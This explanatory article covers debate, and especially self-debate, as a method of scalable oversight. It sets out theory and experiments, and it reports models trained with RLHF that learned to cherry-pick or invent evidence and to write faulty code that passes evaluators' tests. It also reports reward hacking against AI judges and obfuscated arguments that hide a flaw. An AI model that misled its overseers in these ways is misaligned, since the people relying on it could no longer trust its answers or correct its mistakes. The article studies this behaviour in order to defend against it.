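# Can one AI model arguing both sides of a debate reveal the truth?

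## What does it mean for one AI model to argue both sides?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks the answer that seems right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. In most experiments since then, the same language model has argued both sides. Two copies run with identical weights, the numbers learned in training that shape how a model responds to text, but receive opposite instructions. This setup is a self-debate. It is not obvious that a self-debate can give the judge useful information, since the copy assigned to find a mistake is the same model that made it.

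### Why approval is a poor reward

Developers commonly finish training a language model by rewarding outputs that an evaluator approves of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the main model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

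Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with RLHF and paid people to check the outputs, allowing three minutes for an answer about a long story and ten for a computer program. After training, approval of the story answers rose by 9.4 percentage points under one reward model and 6.0 under another, and approval of the programs rose by 14.3, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong outputs more often, by about 24 points on the stories and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. Evaluators would probably have caught some of this with more time, but supervisors are usually short of time.

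AI evaluators have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had one model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning restored, the model made fewer mistakes that it could wrongly approve, and the gap between approval and accuracy shrank to roughly 9 to 13 points. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against a small AI judge all came to earn very high scores from it, while a stronger judge eventually rated them worse.

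Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge the work of a stronger AI system. Debate, one of these methods, changes what the judge reads but does not make the judge more capable.

### A debate step by step

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two players see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads everything and names a winner. Each player tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In some recent experiments, only one player, the proposer, gives and defends an answer, and a critic assesses or attacks it.

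In an invented example, the question is whether a short computer function returns the largest number in any list. The function keeps a running maximum, which starts at zero, and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The proposer says, "Yes. The function compares every number with the running maximum, so it cannot miss a larger one." The critic replies, "For the list −3, −5, the function returns 0, because neither number is larger than zero. But 0 is not in the list." The proposer answers, "People use this function for prices, and prices are not negative." The critic replies, "The question was about any list." The judge would never have found the bug alone, but can trace a list of two numbers by hand, and decides for the critic.

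In training, the judge's verdict then determines each debater's reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample a judge model eight times per debate. The proposer receives the fraction of votes it wins, and the critic receives the rest. If six of the eight votes in the case above went to the critic, the critic would receive 0.75 and the proposer 0.25. Experiments without training don't use rewards. The researchers already know the right answer and count how often the judge finds it.

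The rules differ between experiments. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments assign the correct answer to one debater and an incorrect one to the other, and copies of a single model may need extra rules to keep them on their assigned sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) set two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 against each other and required each to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned position, because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift toward the same position in different words. They also had both copies write at the same time in each round, because earlier evidence suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Other experiments let the debaters read a source text that the judge cannot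 see, using this difference in information to stand in for a gap in ability.

### Three forms of self-debate

In the simplest form, a model argues both sides within a single response. One prompt in *iMAD* (2025) has a model answer a multiple-choice question, argue against its own answer, and then confirm a final choice. Some models do something similar without being prompted. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models questioned themselves much more and shifted perspective far more often in their written reasoning. These habits also became more common when the researchers trained small models with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting. This may well help a model reach right answers, but neither side of the argument is rewarded for winning,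 and the model can drop an awkward objection without penalty.

One model can argue both sides by running as two instances, each with its own context (the text in front of the model when it writes) and the goal of beating the other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their debaters nearly identical prompts apart from the assigned answer, along with a scratchpad that the other participants could not read. One copy could therefore write in its scratchpad that its side is wrong without the other copy seeing it. Because the copies have the same weights, any difference in what they write must come from their prompts, the transcript so far, or the randomness with which a model picks its words.

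In self-play, one model also learns from playing both roles. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, each training batch contained texts that the model wrote as proposer and texts that it wrote as critic, and both updated the same weights. Training the model to attack better therefore also changes how it defends. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on debates that it generated itself, with the judge's confidence in a debater's side as the reward. Their paper also uses "self-play" for test matches between copies that learn nothing from the match, as do Khan and colleagues, which can be confusing.

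The theoretical case for debate concerns players already trained to play well. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) prompted their models to debate without training them to, and they treat their results as a proxy for what training would produce.

### Procedures that resemble self-debate

In a cross-model debate, two differently trained models take opposing sides. Khan and colleagues used both kinds of debate. They ranked debaters by persuasiveness in a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models, in which no debater faced itself. To measure how often the judge found the truth, they had each debater face its own copy.

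Much of the literature uses "debate" to mean a different procedure, consensus debate. As described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), several models answer a question, read one another's answers and write updated ones for a fixed number of rounds. A majority vote often settles the result. The participants are often copies of one model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) traces how this procedure grew out of the judged game of 2018 and how controlled comparisons later qualified its early gains. Participants in a consensus debate can concede to one another without penalty, unlike debaters before a judge, who usually lose if they concede.

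Self-review is even simpler, since a model just rereads its own answer and revises or approves it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares this isolated self-correction with consensus debate among copies. One of Zhou's experiments suggests why self-review can fail. A model told to recompute the solution before judging an answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, with the other answer still in view, it accepted about 1%. Seeing a finished answer seems to make the model more likely to accept it. A critic in a debate also reads the proposer's answer before objecting, so it may be affected in the same way, although the reward for winning gives it a reason to disagree.

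### What experiments compare debate with

A judge who decides correctly after most debates may have already known the answers. Researchers therefore also ask the judge to answer without help from a stronger model. In reading tasks, they often also test a judge who sees the whole source text, which gives an upper bound on accuracy.

A judge working alone is a weak baseline, because any advice might improve on it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge can ask questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time and doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a person faces one persuasive source and cannot tell whether it is honest.

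But an adviser who must defend a falsehood half the time is rather easy to beat, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Two variants are harder to beat. In the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues, the judge reads a case for each answer, but the consultants never see each other's arguments. The judge hears both sides in debate too, so any gain from debate over double consultancy must come from rebuttal.

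Open consultancy lets the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use an AI assistant. Kenton and colleagues approximated it by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Their judges were about as convinced when the model's choice was wrong as when it was right. A developer who trained a model on such verdicts would risk reinforcing its existing mistakes.

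The last comparison is with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) orders the alternatives by how much the judge sees. In plain RLAIF, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. Open consultancy adds the proposer's defence of that answer, and debate adds a critic. Kenton and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding training with a fixed judge model. In their RLAIF baseline, a single player wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and its reward rose during training while its accuracy fell. They also approximated a ceiling by replacing the judge with an automatic checker that had the correct answers. A debate result is most informative when reported with both a baseline and a ceiling like these.

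### Why both sides share the same weights

Irving and colleagues wanted opponents of roughly equal strength. If one player is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute, and the judge learns only who argues better. Using the same weights on both sides is an easy way to match them. It also makes training gradually harder, because whenever one player improves, the other faces a stronger opponent. They modeled debate on the board game Go. A novice cannot assess a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, but can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score.

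Even when both debaters share the same weights, speaking first or last may give one an advantage. "AI safety via debate" (2018) suggests having them make their statements simultaneously, or running two debates with the order reversed. It also suggests letting each player inspect the other's internal computations from earlier turns, so that the two become "one agent competing against itself". According to the paper, intentional lies would then be trivial to discover, though refuting them before a judge might still be hard. In the usual experiments with private scratchpads, the copies don't have this access.

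Later researchers mostly kept pitting a model against a copy of itself. Arnesen and colleagues define debate this way, and Khan and colleagues measure judge accuracy on debates between copies expressly to follow the original motivation. In their main tests in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 on both sides. Michael and colleagues are an exception, because most of their debaters were people.

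Even when the two debaters are equally strong, a verdict can match what the model believes and still be false. If the model in the invented case knows what happens with negative numbers, the critic brings up something the proposer also knew, and the verdict fits both the model's belief and the facts. If the model has never noticed the problem, both copies miss it and argue about something else. The judge may well then accept the answer "yes", which matches the model's belief but is false. "Belief" here can simply mean the answer a model gives when nobody has assigned it a side. Kenton and colleagues treated it this way in 2024 when they asked whether a model can persuade a weaker judge of what it already believes, regardless of the truth. An experiment on self-debate can therefore test whether the procedure shows the judge what the model believes and, separately, whether it shows what is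 true.

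## Why might arguing against itself expose a false answer?

The case for self-debate is that rewarding a critic for finding errors gives it an incentive to examine what the proposer overlooked or avoided. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They did not prove this, and they consider whether it holds in a given setting an empirical question. Much of the later theory is about finding rules under which it would hold.

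### Opposite rewards and equal ability

Irving and colleagues predict how well-trained debaters will behave by looking at the game's Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If refuting a lie is easier than defending one, a player that lies will lose to an opponent that refutes it and would do better to tell the truth, so no equilibrium includes lying. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training would still have to find such an equilibrium, and the researchers know of no theory that guarantees it will. They describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest and forget how to catch lies because they no longer meet any, so whichever player starts lying again wins.

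"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this with a debate about where to go on holiday. The first player says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of destinations, or even of the points about these two. But if the judge can compare any two places, a player who names the second-best place loses to an opponent who names the best one, so the safest opening is to name the best place. If the first player switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, that player has admitted that Bali beats Alaska and should lose. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, and can trust it only because each player had every reason to pick its strongest one.

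Opposite rewards give each copy of the model a reason to expose a false answer rather than agree to it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players when both are honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has an independent measure of honesty, or there would be no need for a debate, so two players with a shared reward could settle on a consistent but false story. Copies of one model would presumably find that easy.

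The argument also needs players of similar ability, but they can be copies of the same model. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving wrote that the theory depends on a "B knows what A knows" condition, where A is the proposer and B the critic. Irving expects that A cannot hide anything from B if the two are the same model or similar ones and B can read A's thoughts, or at least A's context. That would no longer hold if A were a very different model. A copy is therefore a good opponent for catching lies, and perhaps a better one than a different model.

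### What perfect debaters could prove to a weak judge

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. They give the debaters unlimited computing power.

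Without help, this judge can answer only the questions in the class that computer scientists call P. If one debater may supply evidence, the judge can also settle questions in the class NP, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, a judge that can't factor a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. If a second debater may reply, the first debater wins if it has a statement that survives every possible reply, which lets the judge settle still harder questions. Each further turn adds another layer to this condition. With a third turn, for example, the first debater needs a statement that lets it answer every possible reply.

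If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play in a debate decides every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and counting the prime numbers up to a given length. The proof is short because a textbook theorem puts every PSPACE problem into the alternating form above, and a debate plays out that form turn by turn.

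A judge who can do only a modest amount of checking would thus get correct answers to questions whose full working would take longer than the age of the universe to read. "AI Safety via Debate" calls this an analogy and does not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. It takes the analogy to mean that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the method.

### The 2018 image experiment

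Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few bright pixels of each image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The judge chose the one of these two digits that fitted the pixels better. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine wrong digits won.

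The liar had to name its digit before the first move. When the researchers dropped that rule and let the liar win with any wrong digit, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A liar is much harder to catch when it can change its answer during the game. Most of the lies that worked convinced the judge that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not show the judge a dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

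These results fit the theory well, but the conditions were unusually favorable to it. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose the moves for both sides, trying 10,000 continuations per move and using the judge to evaluate the outcomes. Both sides also had access to the correct digit, so neither could argue for a wrong answer by mistake.

### A false total, halved ten times

A small game, adapted from an example that Irving and colleagues give for counting primes, shows how much the theory requires of the critic. Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, and a lying proposer says the total is 50,007. The judge has no time to add up the list. The proposer must state a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the stated total. The true subtotals add up to 50,000, so at least one of the stated ones is false. The critic challenges one half,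 and the proposer must split that half in the same way. The disputed part shrinks to 512 numbers, then 256, and after ten rounds to a single number, which the judge looks up in the list. The judge has done ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions, and doubling the length of the list would add only one round.

A critic that always challenges a false half is certain to win. But the proposer can put the whole error into one half each time, and if the critic ever challenges the other half, the proposer can state correct figures from then on and win. The critic has to choose correctly ten times in a row, so one that picks the false half 90% of the time wins only about 35% of debates (0.9^10), and one that guesses wins about 0.1% (0.5^10). To win nine debates out of ten, the critic needs to choose correctly about 99% of the time.

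For a list this short, any computer can add up both halves and choose correctly. Counting the primes with up to 1,000 binary digits would mean checking about 2^1000 candidates, and the PSPACE theorem covers such cases only by assuming that the critic has unlimited computing power. A player with that much power never makes an honest mistake on these problems, so any false claim it makes is deliberate. The theorem therefore does not cover errors that neither player has detected.

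### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people played the game. Their debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but knew too little physics to solve the problems themselves. The researchers blocked one dishonest tactic after another with new rules. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from making vague statements and choosing a meaning later. A debater may question a copy of its opponent that was saved when the opponent made the statement and hasn't seen the rest of the debate. AI models are easy to copy in this way, but in the human experiments a teammate had to stand in for the copy.

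Even with all the rules in place, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, an enormous product of two primes. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to know which. This is like a critic in the subtotals game who is certain that the total is wrong but has to guess which half contains the error.

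The recipe needs no cryptography. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend each of them with two more assertions of the same kind, which makes four assertions, then eight, and so on, with only one false each time. After ten rounds, one assertion among 1,024 is false.

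Distrusting all long arguments would not solve the judge's problem, because honest arguments are often long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about physics, each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the conclusion. A dishonest critic can insist that such an argument must have a flaw somewhere, which is exactly what an honest critic says about an obfuscated argument. In both cases, the step the judge checks almost always turns out to be fine.

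Barnes and Christiano attribute the problem to the difference between how experts know things and how they can justify them to a layperson. A physicist may distrust an approach because similar approaches have gone wrong before, which is a good reason but not one that a judge can verify step by step. Obfuscation therefore matters even for the more modest of self-debate's two aims, because the judge may be unable to find out that an answer is false even when both copies correctly believe it is.

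They concluded that the original hope had been too optimistic. If the debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can trust roughly those conclusions whose whole argument a debater could write out and a checker could verify. In complexity terms, debate then reaches only the class MA rather than PSPACE. MA resembles NP with a judge who may use random checks. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among debate's requirements.

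### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the proposer write out the complete argument before the critic objects. The critic then names one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the subtotals game, the proposer would write down every subtotal at every level. The critic could check them all and name a place where two subtotals don't add up to the figure above, or where an entry differs from the list. The critic would make one choice instead of ten, and a lying proposer could no longer adjust later figures to suit that choice.

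When human judgements are predictable and fixed, the honest player provably always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For an argument of T steps, the honest player's work grows in proportion to T log T, only a little faster than the argument itself. The number of human judgements stays constant. One intended use is drafting a long contract, where a person would need to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

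Real human judgements vary, so the paper also treats them as probabilities. In one example, a proposer reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study, estimating that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic objects, raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. This works only if small errors in many such estimates cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. The paper expresses this condition with a number K, which limits how much the conclusion can shift when the individual judgements shift slightly. Under this condition, the honest player wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome makes the result more reliable.

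The number of human judgements grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. It can still be large. With K equal to 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect around 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. That figure comes from constants chosen for the proof, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately what a person would say about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems, and they leave open what happens when the human judgements are wrong on some questions. The guarantee also requires that someone be able to write out the full argument in a form that people could check, which excludes much of the expert knowledge that troubled Barnes and Christiano.

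A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read, which it calls debate query complexity. It represents a computation as a circuit of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the name of that gate, its output and its two inputs. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits.

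The same trick also works on the judge's own task. In a 2018-style debate, the judge would have run a long check on the transcript. Here, the proposer writes out that check and the critic points to one mistake in it. The paper proves that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are essentially the PSPACE problems again (strictly, PSPACE with some fixed advice for each length of input). The judge therefore needs to read very little to decide anything that a debate of reasonable length can decide.

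Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for a question of a million bits. By their bounds, 20 is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit. If the judge's check needed a circuit of a million cubed gates, their formula would give about 63 queries. That is still very few, although reading a bit is much easier than deciding whether a paragraph is misleading. The larger limitation is that both debaters are all-powerful in this model, so the result assumes that the critic can always find the flaw and shows how little the judge has to read after that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries would be enough with limited debaters.

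### Putting the burden on the liar

Writing out everything gives up a major attraction of the 2018 game, in which the debaters expand only one branch of a huge argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branching but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. This account follows the July 2026 revision. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version before joining as authors.

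The proposer, called the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its case into a few subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only assigns a probability to the answer and to each subclaim. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it judges most wrong and marks that probability as too high or too low. It then breaks up that subclaim in turn.

The rewards have three parts:

- At the start, the prover receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator's opening estimate agrees with its answer.
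- In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability that its new estimates for the subclaims imply. If the two differ in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains and the estimator loses by the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, the prover pays.
- In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the new estimates. The stakes rise from round to round, so that an estimator caught late loses more than it gained earlier.

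The estimator can respond to the RSA-2048 argument by expressing doubt about both halves, without identifying which one contains a factor. The prover cannot locate the factors either, so it cannot reliably identify which estimate is wrong. More generally, if one of q subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 1/q probability of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 1/q. After a second round of obfuscation, the error shrinks to at most 1/q², so the prover gains very little from a flaw it cannot find.

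The guarantee has two parts. The first limits the reward a dishonest prover can get. For any strategy the prover uses, some estimator keeps its average reward to an amount proportional to how often its answers are correct, plus a small margin. This estimator repeatedly calls the prover itself and does some extra computation, so the process is a kind of self-debate. The second part guarantees an honest prover a minimum reward, even against an estimator of unlimited power, if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it raises and its argument is stable. When both parts apply and the estimator always plays its best response, the prover gets the most reward by answering nearly all questions correctly.

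An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims cause only small errors in its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies support a drug. To overturn that majority, somebody would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. If a conclusion instead needs all 30 of its steps to be right, ρ is 30.

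The subtotals game does poorly by this measure. A total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2 in every round. Over ten rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2^11, or about 0.05% of the largest stake. A trainer would need on the order of a thousand debates to see a useful signal, about as many as with a critic that guesses. The protocol saves effort only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims, such as when many pieces of evidence independently support a conclusion.

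Barnes made a similar point in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct, and Barnes thinks the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some true answers because the prover has only an unstable argument for them, which they present as erring on the side of safety. They suggest, as one option, sending mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

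Another limitation is that the proof shows a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to obtain one. It starts with uniform estimates and corrects them whenever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, and according to the paper, nobody could actually run this procedure. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

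Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small open models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions, starting with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that the players settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies, and they blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. This is only weak evidence against the protocol, because the models were very small and the two sides did not have strictly opposite goals. The estimator learned to match truth labels from stronger models rather than to reduce the prover's reward. Still, the result illustrates that an equilibrium that exists in theory may be hard to reach in training.

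### When neither copy sees the mistake

Suppose now that nobody is lying. The 700th number in the list is 58, but both copies misread it as 53. The proposer therefore states a total that is 5 too low, and the critic, having made the same mistake, agrees with every subtotal. The critic can concede or challenge halves at random, but random challenges reach the 700th number in only about one in 1,024 debates. The judge would have read the number correctly but almost never sees it, so the false total stands.

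Writing out the whole argument does not help here, because the critic shares the proposer's error and finds no step to object to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that, after training, people trust the proposer's output as long as the critic points out no flaw. Under that rule, people would accept the shared error. The theorem remains true, but one of its conditions has failed, since the honest critic no longer correctly predicts what a person would say about each step. Saving the judge reading time does not help either, because it depends on a critic that points to the right place.

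Prover-estimator debate handles errors that neither side can locate somewhat better, as long as the estimator has a roughly accurate rate for such errors. For example, it may have learned from earlier human verdicts that this model misreads one number in a thousand. It would then give the sum of 1,024 numbers only about a 36% chance of being right, and a prover that has no more information could not gain by disputing that estimate.

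An error is harder to expose when both sides are confident in the wrong answer. The ideal estimator in the theorem would still keep the prover's average reward down, but only because the proof constructs it with access to the truth. A trained copy of the prover lacks that access, so it would give the wrong total a high probability, and the prover would receive its opening reward for a false answer. The guarantee for honest provers also no longer applies, because it requires a prover that can answer every subclaim correctly, and a model that misreads the 700th number cannot.

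Irving's condition that B knows what A knows therefore makes a copy well suited to catching lies but gives it no advantage in catching honest mistakes. How much that matters in practice depends on how often copies of a model make the same mistakes, which researchers have begun to measure.

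## What can a second copy add if it knows only what the first one knows?

Two copies of a model learned from the same data and have the same weights, so neither can introduce a fact that the other hasn't learned. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a debate between identical models reaches no better answer than one of them could reach by judging its own outputs. This is the strongest theoretical argument against self-debate, but the assumptions leave out much of the difficulty that debate is meant to address.

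### Why identical models gain nothing in theory

Language models represent text internally as lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that the arrows for everything one model can output lie in a subspace, which in three dimensions would be a line or plane through the origin. Copies of a model have the same subspace, while models that learned from different data have subspaces at an angle to each other.

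Young also assumes a linear scoring rule. A fixed direction, w, represents everything the judge wants, and an output scores higher the further its arrow extends along w. The best score a single model can reach, K, is the length of w's projection, or shadow, on the model's subspace. Since w has length 1, K lies between 0 and 1.

A second model helps if it can represent a part of w that the first cannot. The private information value, η (eta), is the length of that part. Young assumes that a well-played debate gives access to everything in the two subspaces combined. The private part is at right angles to the first model's subspace, so by Pythagoras's theorem the debate can reach a score of √(K² + η²). If K is the score of the better single model, the debate advantage is

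Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

Suppose the better model scores 0.6 alone. If η is 0.1, the advantage is √0.37 − 0.6, or about 0.008. If η is 0.6, the advantage is about 0.25. A little private knowledge adds almost nothing because, for small η, the advantage is roughly proportional to the square of η.

Two copies have no private knowledge, so η and Δ are both 0. Young states as a corollary that models with the same subspace do equally well in debate and in RLAIF, where one model judges its own outputs against written principles. Irving and colleagues recommended identical weights, which Young treats as the degenerate case where debate has no advantage.

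Different knowledge does not guarantee a gain either. In one of Young's examples, each debater has half of a good answer and receives a bonus for arguing only for its own position. If the bonus is larger than the benefit of combining the halves, both debaters argue only for their own positions and the judge never gets the full answer.

### What the theorem leaves out

The result for identical models follows almost directly from Young's definition of debate. In the formula, a debate only pools what two models know, so a second model with the same knowledge adds nothing. The formula has no term for an objection that helps a judge see why an answer is wrong.

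The judge in the theorem needs no such help, because Young assumes a judge who scores every output perfectly. A developer with such a judge could simply train a single model on the scores, but real judges are imperfect, which is why scalable oversight exists.

Young accepts that real judges make mistakes, but thinks this doesn't matter when the debaters share all their knowledge, because debate and RLAIF then lead to the same answer. That does not follow if the critic's objection changes what the judge notices. In the invented example of the faulty function, both copies may know about the bug, so η is 0, but the judge still needs the critic's counterexample to notice the bug.

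Young also assumes that both debaters play optimally, so Δ is an upper bound on the value of debate. But Young notes that real debaters might exceed it if reading an opponent's argument activates knowledge a model wasn't using. The linear scoring rule is another simplification, since a real standard such as "helpful, harmless, and honest" combines several conditions and thresholds. Young thinks the rule is easiest to defend when the outputs being compared are all close to one optimum.

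Finally, the formula assumes the single model gives the best answer its knowledge allows. A model's first answer is often worse than that, and a second copy may recover some of the difference.

### Recognising an answer that the model could not produce

One reason for the shortfall is that a model can recognise some answers it cannot produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this generation–verification gap using invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They trained models from four open families, at two sizes each. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

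The gap also appears in much larger models. When the researchers asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. But when asked about proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If two people propose different scores, one of them correct, and ask GPT 5.4 about each, it will accept only the correct score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

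A debate over two assigned answers puts a model in a similar position, so it may draw on knowledge it wouldn't use if asked directly. But in many debate experiments researchers supply the right answer, whereas in practical use the model would have to propose it. Researchers also supplied the wrong basketball scores, and a model may find its own wrong answers harder to reject.

A critic that still confirms old facts might also let an outdated answer pass. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models stated only the new answer but still confirmed both the old answer and the new one.

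In mathematics, too, checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended problems and then checked each step of their own work. The models consistently labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same figure for both, so these models must have flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

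### Can models correct themselves?

A model that can spot its own mistakes should be able to fix them. If a model can correct an answer without outside help, why did it not give the correct answer in the first place? This question is central to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single review. Earlier researchers had reported gains from the same procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

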